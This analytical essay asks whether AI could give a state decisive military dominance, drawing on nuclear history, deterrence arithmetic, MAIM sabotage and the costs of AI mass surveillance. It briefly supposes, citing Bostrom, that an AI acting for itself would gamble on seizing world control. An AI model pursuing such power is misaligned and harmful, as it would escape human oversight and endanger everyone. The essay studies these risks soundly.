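The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country to have one until the Soviet test of 29 August 1949. Despite this monopoly, the Soviet Union kept control of Eastern Europe and built its own bomb. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a scholarly account of the period, gives the size of the American arsenal.

| Year | Warheads | Combined yield (megatons) |
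|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

Until mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 American bombers could carry atomic bombs, and they needed bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb. Together, the assembly teams could prepare two bombs a day, so readying all 50 of the 1948 warheads would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force late that year, he ordered a simulated attack. The crews made 303 runs without a successful hit and typically missed by about 3 kilometres, too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to be effective.

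The Soviet Union also had about 175 divisions, while Western countries had roughly ten available to meet an attack in Europe. American planners expected the Red Army to overrun the continent in about six months, or as little as two on some estimates. They planned to retreat, bomb Soviet industry and raise a large army, because they did not think atomic bombing would win the war by itself.

The American nuclear monopoly probably made Stalin more cautious. He dropped his request for an occupation zone in Japan, withdrew from Iran and let a dispute over the Turkish Straits lapse. When he cut the land routes to Berlin in June 1948, he left the air routes open, and he later ended the blockade rather than fight over the American airlift. He privately feared a nuclear attack, though there is little direct evidence that this fear shaped his decisions about Berlin.

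American leaders were reluctant to use the bomb again. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both argued for preventive war at times, according to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*. But President Truman kept the weapons out of military hands in peacetime. In 1946 his government proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet foreign minister, Molotov, rejected as "a veiled monopoly for the United States", as American Scientist recounts.

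It is unclear whether the United States lacked a decisive advantage or had one and declined to use it. One commenter on Grace's notes thinks the country could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly replacing the bombs. Another replies that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. The difficulty of delivering the bombs makes the second commenter more persuasive, at least up to 1948.

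The American arsenal more than tripled in the last year of the US nuclear monopoly, so a few more years might have changed the answer. But the Americans didn't know how long the monopoly would last. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, they put great effort into predicting the first Soviet bomb, and it still surprised even those whose forecasts were about right.

A commenter in *the abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a forum discussion, points out that whether an advantage is decisive also depends on its owner's values. Killing millions would have been politically unacceptable in the United States except in self-defence. Dialogue Review, drawing on Bostrom, suggests that AI could weaken this restraint, because a country able to disarm its rivals without killing anyone would face much less serious consequences for dominating them. Bostrom also thinks an AI acting for itself would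 be more willing than a government to gamble on taking control of the world, because governments fear losing what they already have and their own supporters may turn against them.

### Inventing weapons sooner

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known argument that faster science would bring military dominance. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He thinks a lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991.

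In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead by Aschenbrenner's estimate, won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition's advantages were fairly ordinary improvements in equipment, such as guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

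The numbers in this comparison fit Aschenbrenner's forecast. If military technology advances ten times faster than normal, a rival two years behind on the same path is 20 years behind by today's standards. At four times the normal pace, the most pessimistic of the earlier estimates for research, the rival would be only 8 years behind. Aschenbrenner also suggests that a lead of months could be decisive. For a three-month lead to equal 20 years of normal progress, technology would have to advance 80 times faster than normal, which is far more than a century of progress in a decade. His other reason for thinking a short lead could be decisive is that the first superintelligent systems might be able to shut down an enemy's forces by hacking them.

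The Gulf War is weaker evidence than the casualty figures suggest. The coalition bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground war, and its members' economies were far larger than Iraq's, so technology was only one of its advantages. The victory was also limited. Iraq left Kuwait, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years, and the Americans who removed him then faced a long insurgency.

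The Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, which commenters on Grace's notes discuss, came closer to complete domination. A few hundred Spaniards with better weapons brought down states of millions, with major help from disease and large numbers of local allies.

An invention also has to become equipment that troops can use. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing technology advance ten times faster. Ten years later, the technology would have made a century of progress, and the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on patrol. They warn that new science could overtake existing defence plans in this way. However, the country that made the discoveries would have slow shipyards too. It would probably gain most at first from software, sensors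 and small drones, which it could add to its forces within months.

### Producing more arms

A country could also win with existing weapons if it built enough of them. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories making millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. The value of a head start in production depends on how fast output grows. The table shows the leader's output as a multiple of its rival's, assuming the rival follows the same growth path but starts later.

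| Lead | 3% growth a year | 30% growth a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.01 | 1.14 | 1.4 |
| 1 year | 1.03 | 1.30 | 2 |
| 2 years | 1.06 | 1.69 | 4 |
| 3 years | 1.09 | 2.20 | 8 |

At 3% annual growth, a two-year lead means 6% more output than a rival, which would hardly affect the military balance. If output doubles every year, the same lead means four times the rival's output.

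The fourfold advantage would take time to appear, though. Binder estimates that an economy like today's would take 4.3 years to double for the first time, even if machines could do all the work. At that average pace, a two-year lead would mean only about 38% more output. The advantage would also fade once the leader ran short of land or energy, because its rival would reach the same limits two years later.

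The countries may not start out equal either. China already manufactures more than the United States, so an American lead in AI would first have to make up that difference. Fourfold output may also not be enough. In 1949 the United States had nuclear weapons and an economy nearly three times as large as the Soviet one, but it did not gain dominance over the Soviet Union.

A decisive strategic advantage has to hold against all other countries at once. If a country with a quarter of the world's output grew fourfold while the others didn't grow at all, it would have about 57% of the total. That would put it in a very strong position, but the other countries could still resist together.

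A company would find dominance much harder to achieve. In a guest contribution to Grace's notes, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimates that a project with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A thousandfold rise would still leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. He considers such a jump conceivable but unlikely, and expects a small group to sell its technology long before then.

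### Cyber attack and command

Hacking needs no new factories, so a short lead could matter more in cyber attack than in production. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. According to Fattahi (2026), in a summary of the same name, the report found that AI agents reached the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests in May, the newest models did better on cyber tasks than expected from the earlier trend.

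These results show that AI can do skilled hacking, but not that it could disable an army. Competition organisers build targets with weaknesses that contestants can find in the time allowed. Armed forces keep some systems off the internet, and can fall back on radios and paper maps when other systems fail. They can also use AI to find and fix their own weaknesses before an enemy finds them. A successful attack might therefore blind a country's forces for only hours or days, and the attacker would need other forces ready to strike in that time.

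AI might also make better decisions than enemy commanders. Pruet and colleagues consider how many moves ahead each side can plan. Suppose capturing a poorly guarded supply depot looks worthwhile for the first seven moves, but on the eighth the attackers are cut off. A commander who plans only six moves ahead will fall into the trap, while one who plans ten moves ahead can avoid it and set similar traps for others. In this example, planning seven moves ahead is no better than planning three, but planning eight is far better. A gradual improvement in AI could therefore suddenly change what it can do on the battlefield.

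Planning ahead helps less when a commander doesn't know where the enemy is, so real gains would probably be less abrupt. *Off Target* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that China's military is looking to use language models throughout its command and intelligence systems. CNAS is mainly concerned with alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what its operators intend. An army that handed decisions to AI before solving that problem might move faster than its enemy but make worse mistakes.

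### Whether a lead would last

In the historical cases Bostrom considered, the leading project was usually a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. The gap in AI may be at the short end of that range. Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that only a few countries produce the most advanced models, but many groups are not far behind. Some developers also publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone with enough chips can run the models.

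Even a short lead could grow if AI speeds up AI research. In the accelerating example of this feedback loop, a rival six months behind falls from half the leader's software performance to a seventh. Pruet and colleagues add that models tend to improve at mathematics, coding and writing together, so whoever first reaches one important threshold may reach many others first.

Aschenbrenner doubts that the United States would keep its lead without much better security. In 2024 he rated Chinese models as no better than those of second-tier American companies, but he thought China could catch up by building more and stealing the rest. In a decade, China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total. Its best AI chips gave only a third to a half of the performance of Nvidia's for the same money, but he did not think this would stop China from catching up.

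He expected American companies' better algorithms to be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power, but said that China could easily steal them. It could also steal the weights of a finished model. A spy who stole the design of an atomic bomb still needed plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas a thief with a model's weights needs only computers to run it. But if the leader had enough computers to run ten times as many copies, it would still have ten times as many automated researchers.

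Rivals might also attack before the lead became decisive. Pruet and colleagues argue that if AI's benefits arrive gradually, a country that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting. But if it expects a sudden and decisive loss, it has a stronger reason to strike first at the leader's data centres. Openly pursuing a decisive strategic advantage may therefore grow more dangerous as the argument that AI could provide one becomes more convincing.

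The political scientist Jeffrey Ding questions whether being first matters so much. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the countries that rose furthest in past industrial revolutions were those that spread general-purpose technologies most widely through their economies. Germany led in new industries such as chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy, partly because it trained many more ordinary engineers, who put better machine tools to use across its industries. Japan later led in parts of electronics, but American firms made wider use of computers.

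On this view, a country with slightly worse AI in every factory and army unit could overtake one that kept the best model in a few laboratories. However, Ding's cases took decades and concern economic power. They are good evidence that inventing a technology doesn't automatically bring dominance, but weaker evidence about a weapon that could win a war in its first month. AI workers might also spread faster than machine tools did, because they could help organisations learn to use them.

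### OpenAI's interviews and RAND's studies

People with experience of government tend to agree with Ding about adoption. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior figures in national security, economics and science, and thank 18 people for speaking with them. One interviewee, former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, compared armed forces that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". Many of the others also saw adoption as the decisive factor. None was confident that they could predict how AI would affect security.

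The paper reports these views mostly as quotations, so it is better evidence of what experienced officials worry about than of how many hold each opinion. Nearly everyone thanked in the paper built their career in the United States, and one is OpenAI's own chief economist. OpenAI sells AI to governments and could benefit from the closer cooperation with AI companies that the paper recommends.

The main conclusion of *Introducing Our Chief Futurist* is that nobody knows enough about AI's future abilities to plan well. If important abilities require far more computing power than anyone has yet used, only the United States and perhaps China could develop them, and other countries might become militarily irrelevant. If they require little computing power, small groups could develop dangerous weapons. Baker, who wrote the piece as OpenAI's head of national security policy, calls this uncertainty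 "itself a source of strategic risk".

In 2025 RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the US military, published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of different views on how progress towards AGI could affect stability between countries. The initiative behind it takes donations from several philanthropic funders, including Open Philanthropy, which created the definition of transformative AI. Another RAND paper from that year, on five hard national security problems that AGI could cause, separates the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon" from a broader shift in national power. People often confuse the two when they argue about AI and war, though a country could gain a great deal of power over 20 years without ever having a weapon that its rivals couldn't counter.

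Another RAND study looks at four contests within warfare: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. AI could help both sides of each. For example, it can improve the sensors used to find tanks, but it can also produce more convincing decoys. A lead in AI would be most valuable where AI helped one side of a contest much more than the other.

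### Drones in recent wars

The war in Ukraine is the best recent evidence on cheap drones. Pruet and colleagues cite it to show how unmanned systems and digital operations can undermine assumptions about large weapons platforms. Ukraine, with almost no navy, used drone boats and missiles to drive much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet away from the Ukrainian coast. In June 2025 it used more than 100 small drones, smuggled into Russia in lorries, to hit long-range bombers at several air bases.

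Neither success ended the war. More than three years after the invasion of February 2022, drones had made it very dangerous to move near the front, which mostly helped the defending side. Each side also copied the other quickly. In 2024 Russia began using drones steered through fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't stop, and Ukraine soon had its own. AI played a fairly small part, because people still piloted most of the drones, though some had software that guided them over the last stretch to a target. Since neither country was far ahead of the other in AI, the war is a poor test of what a lead of decades would do.

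Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies stopped "99%" of about 300 missiles, though many were slow drones. Superior technology clearly protected Israel that night, but Israel also had days of warning and help from several countries. When Iran fired roughly 180 ballistic missiles that October, more of them got through.

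## Whether nuclear deterrence would still hold

If the Iranian missiles that got through to Israel in October 2024 had carried nuclear warheads, a handful could have destroyed its largest cities. A country with a lead in AI would therefore need far better protection from a nuclear-armed rival than from one without nuclear weapons, and any decisive strategic advantage would depend on getting that protection.

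The main obstacle is the rival's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. When two countries both have it, a nuclear attack by either would probably ruin both, which strategists call mutual assured destruction. To escape this, a country would need a disarming first strike, which destroys or disables so many of its rival's weapons that the rival can't retaliate seriously, or missile defences that stop nearly everything the rival launches, or a combination of the two.

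### What the ability to retaliate protects

North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and less than half that of South Korea. In RAND's collection of views on AGI, the political scientist James Fearon points out that a country so weak would once have needed a powerful ally to survive, but its nuclear weapons now make it too dangerous to invade. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made a similar point about Russia in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, but the United States can't force Russia to give way on the issues Russia cares about most.

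These cases count against the argument that explosive growth alone would bring dominance. Even if output doubled every year, a two-year lead would give a fourfold advantage in output, much smaller than the one the United States already has over Russia.

Fearon compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

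The threat of nuclear retaliation doesn't protect everything. A threat to start a nuclear war is believable from a government that faces overthrow, but much less so from one that might lose a remote island. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the rest depend on allies or have no nuclear protection. A leader in AI could therefore win many smaller disputes, and dominate some non-nuclear countries, without weakening anyone's second-strike capability. That would fall short of a decisive strategic advantage but could still change many people's lives.

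### A strike that destroys 95% of an arsenal

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence. In its summary of their interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (2026), 80,000 Hours gives the example of a 95% effective first strike, which would leave 15 warheads from an arsenal of 300, roughly the size of France's.

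The table shows how close to perfect an attack on 300 warheads would have to be. It assumes the attacker has the same, independent chance of destroying each warhead. The last column adds missile defences that stop 80% of the surviving warheads.

| Share of warheads destroyed | Average number left | Chance that none is left | Chance that none lands, with defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | Almost zero | 0.2% |
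| 95% | 15 | Almost zero | 5% |
| 99% | 3 | 5% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% | 94% |

Even a 99% effective strike, backed by defences far better than any country has today, would be little better than a coin toss.

Warheads' chances of surviving aren't independent, because many of them share a submarine or a base. Suppose all 300 were spread evenly across ten submarines, and the attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each submarine. An average of 15 warheads would still survive, but the attacker would now have a 60% chance of destroying them all and a 40% chance of facing at least 30. Depending on how the warheads are grouped, a 95% effective strike could therefore make losing several cities nearly certain, or leave the attacker a 60% chance of losing none. Few leaders seem likely to accept either risk.

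Specialists disagree about how much a partial success would matter. Winter-Levy says most academics think the exact number of surviving weapons hardly matters, since even 10% of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would devastate the United States. But the US government has long planned to limit the damage from a nuclear war, because it considers losing two cities very different from losing 20. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy, likewise considered an attack with five weapons very different from one with 300.

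She is surely right about the difference in suffering, and a government that expected to lose two cities might take more risks in a crisis than one that expected to lose 20. But to impose its will on a rival, a country would have to be ready to lose two cities for something less than its own survival. The rival's government would be fighting for its existence, so it would probably still outbid the attacker in Fearon's auction.

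Winter-Levy and Lalwani give several other reasons to expect deterrence to last:

- **Countermeasures:** a rival would respond to any improvement in the leader's forces, often cheaply. Decoys and camouflage don't require advanced AI.
- **Testing:** nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against the real target, so a president would have to trust an AI system's claim that it would work.
- **Automatic or delegated retaliation:** destroying a government may not prevent its revenge. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions for that situation.
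- **Slow institutions:** armed forces would need time to test and adopt new systems even if the technology arrived overnight.

Missile defence is also very expensive. Winter-Levy mentions an American proposal that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's.

Most of these reasons assume that rivals have time to respond. Winter-Levy accepts that rivals might be vulnerable for a while if AI improved faster than they could adapt. The danger would be greatest if the leader gained its advantage by analysing intelligence it already had, because its rivals might not notice. New missile defences would take years to build and would be much easier to see.

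### What had changed before AI

Concern about second-strike forces is older than the current interest in AI. Keir Lieber of Georgetown University and Daryl Press of Dartmouth College warned in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending, and they still held that view 17 years later, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*. In a 2017 article, *The New Era of Counterforce*, they argued that more accurate weapons had made hardened sites less safe and that better sensors had made mobile forces harder to hide.

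Lieber and Press also thought greater accuracy could reduce the number of people a first strike would kill. Cold War planners expected one to kill tens of millions, partly because inaccurate missiles needed very powerful warheads. More accurate missiles could use much smaller warheads. Leaders might then be more willing to consider a strike, though they would still have to worry about retaliation.

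No country has attempted a disarming strike since 2006, but this is only weak evidence that Lieber and Press were wrong. A government might refrain because it couldn't succeed, wasn't sure it could, or didn't want to start a nuclear war. China has also responded to the trend they described, roughly doubling its arsenal since 2019 by outside estimates.

### Pimpale's six conditions

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks AI could make a disarming strike realistic by the mid-2030s. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists six things an attacker would have to achieve at the same time. The reasons for doubt in the table come mostly from Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani.

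| Condition | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| The rival can't launch its missiles on warning of an attack | Nobody could test this in advance without risking war |
| The attacker destroys the rival's submarines | A single submarine may carry up to 200 warheads |
| The attacker destroys the rival's mobile launchers | Concealment and decoys are cheap |
| The attacker destroys the rival's silos | The rival may launch first, though silos at least can't move |
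| Missile defences stop whatever survives | Decoys usually cost less than interceptors |
| Leaders overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons | They would be gambling their own cities on an untested plan |

If each condition had an independent 90% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all six would be 53%. The real conditions are linked, which helps the attacker. Cheaper engineering could make several of them easier to meet, and Pimpale notes that strong missile defences would allow a less thorough first strike. But with linked conditions, one false assumption, for example about how well AI can detect deception, could also undermine the whole plan.

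### The cost-exchange ratio

Pimpale argues that these conditions have been out of reach mainly because they cost too much. He measures this with the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends on an extra weapon with what the other side must spend to neutralise it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and its interceptor costs $10 million. The defender would have to spend ten times as much as its rival, so it would lose the race unless it was far richer.

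He expects AI to cut the leader's costs for military hardware about tenfold by doing most of the design, engineering and paperwork. If its rival's costs stayed the same, the leader's interceptors could go from costing more than the missiles they stop to costing less. In his example, an interceptor costs $100,000, a tenth as much as the missile.

But that example requires a hundredfold fall in the price of interceptors. A tenfold fall, from $10 million to $1 million, would only make the two sides' costs equal. That would still be a major change, since a richer country could then outspend its rival. The example also leaves out decoys. If each missile carried nine decoys that the defences couldn't tell apart from the warhead, the defender would need ten interceptors per missile, which would cancel out a tenfold fall in price.

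Pimpale's evidence for the tenfold fall is also fairly thin. He looks at the accounts of two space-launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48% of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22% on administration. If AI made both free and nothing else changed, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. For a tenfold fall, the cost of making and operating the products would also have to drop by about 70 to 80%.

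He has a partial answer, because some of the production cost also pays for thinking. Specialised components are expensive largely because their makers spread research and testing over few sales, and military products involve even more paperwork. But he says his forecast doesn't depend on better robots, and a tenfold fall looks optimistic without them. The industrial explosion that Binder describes would make it look much more plausible, but would also give rivals a very visible warning.

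The forecast also assumes that the country keeps its lead while it builds and deploys everything it needs. A rival two years behind in AI would begin to get the same savings two years later, possibly before the leader had finished.

### How likely specialists find it

Fearon calls the end of mutual vulnerability unlikely. He complains that we can't discuss policy sensibly if we may credit AI with any ability that physics permits. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose work he cites, goes further, arguing that even a superintelligent computer could not solve some of the problems involved because it would lack the information. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) finds it unclear whether AI will undermine second-strike forces and says there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim.

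None of them gives a probability. Most know more about nuclear strategy than about AI, though Pimpale's background is in computer science and AI testing. Winter-Levy and Lalwani say experts in the two fields need to talk to each other much more. The specialists' doubts are convincing if AI progress takes a decade or more to change armed forces. They are less reassuring if a century of military research could happen in a few years, because nobody knows which of today's countermeasures would still work.

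### What a lagging country could do

A country that feared for its deterrent could build more weapons. If the leader's strike improved from 95% to 99% effective, the lagging country would need 1,500 warheads instead of 300 to expect the same 15 survivors. Whether it could keep building enough would depend largely on the cost-exchange ratio. If the leader could counter each new weapon for less than it cost to build, the lagging country would eventually run out of money, though it might delay that by choosing the weapons hardest to counter.

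It could also raise its alert level, by preparing to launch as soon as it detected an attack or by letting junior commanders launch if they lost contact with the government. These changes are cheap and quick, and they make a disarming strike harder, but they also make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

Negotiation would be safer, but Pimpale doubts that the leader would agree to a treaty that benefited only its rival. This seems too pessimistic, because the leader would also gain if a treaty stopped its rival from putting its forces on high alert, since an accidental launch would hit the leader's cities. The leader might also share some of AI's benefits so that its rival would rather wait than fight. Karl Mueller, another contributor to RAND's collection, uses Japan in 1941 to show that a desperate country may start a war it is likely to lose.

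A treaty covering AI itself would be difficult to check. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for RAND, argue that military and civilian AI are so similar that inspectors would need access to a country's military and commercial secrets. A limit on missile interceptors would probably be easier to check, because rivals can count at least some of them.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Kimball wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (September 2026) that the Trump administration had since failed to engage constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons. Kimball heads the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for treaties like New START.

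### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A lagging country could instead threaten the leader's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a deterrence system based on such threats. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that great powers would fear for their survival if a rival alone developed superintelligence, according to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. They would therefore stop the rival with cyberattacks on data centres or even military strikes on the computers and power supplies used for training. If every country expected this, none would try to race ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think sabotage is easy enough that the great powers are already in roughly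 this position.

One important weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that MAIM requires a country to attack before its rival has done any harm, so the country must judge correctly how close the rival is to superintelligence. A country that threatens nuclear retaliation has to act only after it has been attacked, and it knows when that has happened.

It may be very hard to judge when a rival has deployed superintelligence. In 1949, aircraft carrying special filters collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet atomic test, and some American officials still refused to believe the result. An essay published by the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that there will probably be no such evidence when a country first deploys superintelligence. Without it, a rival might attack a harmless project or wait until it was too late. Pimpale thinks sabotage would work only early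 on, because by the time the lead was large, a sufficiently capable AI would already exist.

Another problem, according to Mueller, is that the attacks a country could most easily deny would probably do the least damage. A quiet cyberattack might delay a training run by a few weeks. Missile strikes on many data centres could do much more damage, but everyone would know who was responsible, and the victim might have nuclear weapons. Mueller also questions whether China would want to attack at all. It might prefer to let American companies do the expensive research, then steal the results and use them more widely.

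MAIM could still discourage a country from openly racing for dominance, since even a modest risk of sabotage or war might make cooperation look better. But it is much less convincing as a guarantee that no country will get far ahead. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive, a lagging country also has less reason to risk sabotage or war, because it could still retaliate against a rival with superintelligence.

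### The danger of expecting to lose a deterrent

Governments may react to the prospect of a disarming strike long before anyone could carry one out. Pimpale expects countries worried about their deterrents to build more weapons, allow less time for decisions and target each other's satellites and chip factories. In RAND's collection, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns that a country might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its weapons. Leaders would be acting on beliefs about AI that could easily be wrong.

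Russia has already done something similar. Fearon says that worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo that such defences couldn't stop. Yet American defences are nowhere near able to stop Russia's existing missiles. Kimball similarly describes the United States, Russia and China as upgrading their arsenals to address "perceived nuclear deterrence gaps".

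Uncertainty could also make an attack less likely. A government that wasn't sure whether AI had found its rival's weapons or only decoys would have good reason not to strike. The Modern War Institute essay acknowledges both possibilities. This restraining effect is probably stronger in peacetime, when waiting carries little risk. In a crisis, each side might fear that the other was about to attack, and waiting could seem riskier than striking.

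Horowitz thinks a country's confidence in its second-strike forces will largely determine how recklessly it uses AI in its nuclear systems. A confident country can wait for a person to check a warning, while a fearful one may want a machine to respond faster. He especially worries about the early years of a technology, when people tend to trust it more than they should. France, China, Britain and the United States have all said they will keep AI out of key decisions on using nuclear weapons. In July 2026 a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts appealed in Rome for governments to go further, but Kimball notes there are still no agreed definitions or means of enforcement.

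In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm and reported a malfunction to his superiors, but he had very little evidence and only minutes to decide. A country that feared losing its deterrent might give its officers even less time, or replace them with software.

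## Surveillance when watching costs almost nothing

A government might use AI to control its own people even if it could never disarm its rivals. Phones, cameras and payment systems already record far more than any police force can examine, so surveillance has depended mainly on how many people a government can pay to review the data and decide what matters. AI could do that work for very little money, which is why Karnofsky listed surveillance as a possible example of transformative AI.

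It is less certain that a government that understands more of what its people say can control them better.

### The Stasi's staff

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, are the usual measure of how much labour mass surveillance used to take. They had about 91,000 full-time employees at the end, according to Gieseke in *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, a handbook from the Stasi files archive. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports a historian's count of about 189,000 informers in 1989. In a country of 16 million, that was one full-time employee for every 176 people and one informer for every 85. At the same ratios, China would need about 8 million employees and more than 16 million informers.

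These ratios overstate how many people were watching, because the Stasi also guarded buildings, checked passports and spied abroad.

The Stasi had to find people it could trust, as well as pay them. According to Gieseke, it feared enemy agents so much that it applied strict political standards to every employee, from kitchen staff to the minister. Informers mostly acted out of political conviction, according to DW. A government that used software instead would need far fewer people it could trust, although it would still have to trust those running it.

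### Ten million hours of speech a day

Suppose a government records one hour of speech a day from each of 10 million people. At 150 words a minute, an hour of speech is about 9,000 words, or 12,000 tokens. The government would then have 120 billion tokens to read every day.

In August 2025, OpenAI's list price per million tokens of input text was $1.25 for GPT-5 and $0.05 for GPT-5 nano, the smallest version. The table compares these prices with the cost of human listeners paid $10 an hour.

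| Listener | Cost per day | Cost per person monitored, per year |
|---|---|---|
| People | $100 million | $3,650 |
| GPT-5 | $150,000 | $5.50 |
| GPT-5 nano | $6,000 | $0.22 |

The same ability probably costs less now, if prices have kept falling as MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. It would also be hard to find enough human listeners, because the job would take 1.25 million people working eight hours every day, one for every eight people monitored. If all the Stasi's full-time staff had only listened, they could have covered an hour a day for less than 5% of the population.

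The table leaves out several costs, including that of turning speech into text. At OpenAI's long-standing list price of $0.006 a minute, transcription would cost $3.6 million a day, 24 times as much as having GPT-5 read the result, though a government that ran its own speech software would probably pay much less. Even at the list price, human listeners would cost about 27 times as much as transcription and reading combined. Reading would also cost more if the model needed context. To read each day's speech together with the previous month's, GPT-5 would have to process about 30 times as much text.

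The government would also need microphones or access to people's phones to get the recordings, and people who knew about the surveillance might talk outdoors or speak in hints. Police, courts and prisons would cost as much per case as before.

### Ten thousand false alarms

Now suppose that 100 of the 10 million people are planning an attack, and that the software wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. It would flag about 10,000 innocent people. Even if it also caught all 100 plotters, they would make up only about 1% of the people flagged. For plotters to make up half, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

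If the software made this judgement every day, and its mistakes fell on people at random, it would flag about 31% of the innocent population at least once in a year. If an officer needed a full day to clear each person flagged, the government would need 10,000 officers just for this work. Investigating these false alarms would take up much of the labour that AI saved on listening.

Having GPT-5 reread the 10,000 flagged conversations as a second check would cost about $150. If it correctly cleared 99% of them, only 100 innocent people would remain on the list. But the two checks would probably share some mistakes. For example, both might flag a person describing the plot of a thriller.

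False alarms are a much smaller problem for a government looking for something common. If a million of the 10 million people criticised their ruler in private, and the software caught 90% of them, it would flag 900,000 people correctly and 9,000 wrongly. A dictator could therefore identify ordinary critics quite accurately with software that was nearly useless for finding a few terrorists.

A dictator may also care less about punishing the innocent. Someone considering a plot would compare near-certain arrest with a 0.1% chance of arrest for doing nothing, and might well be deterred even though 99% of those arrested were innocent. The deterrent would weaken if arrests happened every day, because people might conclude that obedience didn't protect them.

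### From watching to punishing

The savings matter much less for targeted surveillance, in which police follow people they already suspect, because most governments can afford to tap a few hundred phones. Cheap interpretation changes what governments can afford in mass surveillance, in which they record everyone and look for suspects afterwards.

In automated enforcement, software also imposes the penalty. Speed cameras that issue fines are a mild example. A harsher government could have software block a person's bank account or refuse to sell her a train ticket, with no official approving the decision.

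Cheaper targeted surveillance would almost certainly not change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Mass surveillance could transform private life wherever a government used it, but the government would still need people to act on what it learned. Automated enforcement is the most likely of the three to have effects on that scale, because it would reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs. But it would probably do so only if it kept dictatorships in power across much of the world.

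### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of China, provides the most careful evidence on whether AI helps a government suppress protest. The researchers searched nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 companies that make facial-recognition software. One contract, with a police department in Heilongjiang province, called for a system covering at least 30 million people. The researchers compared police purchases with 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported in the news between 2014 and 2020.

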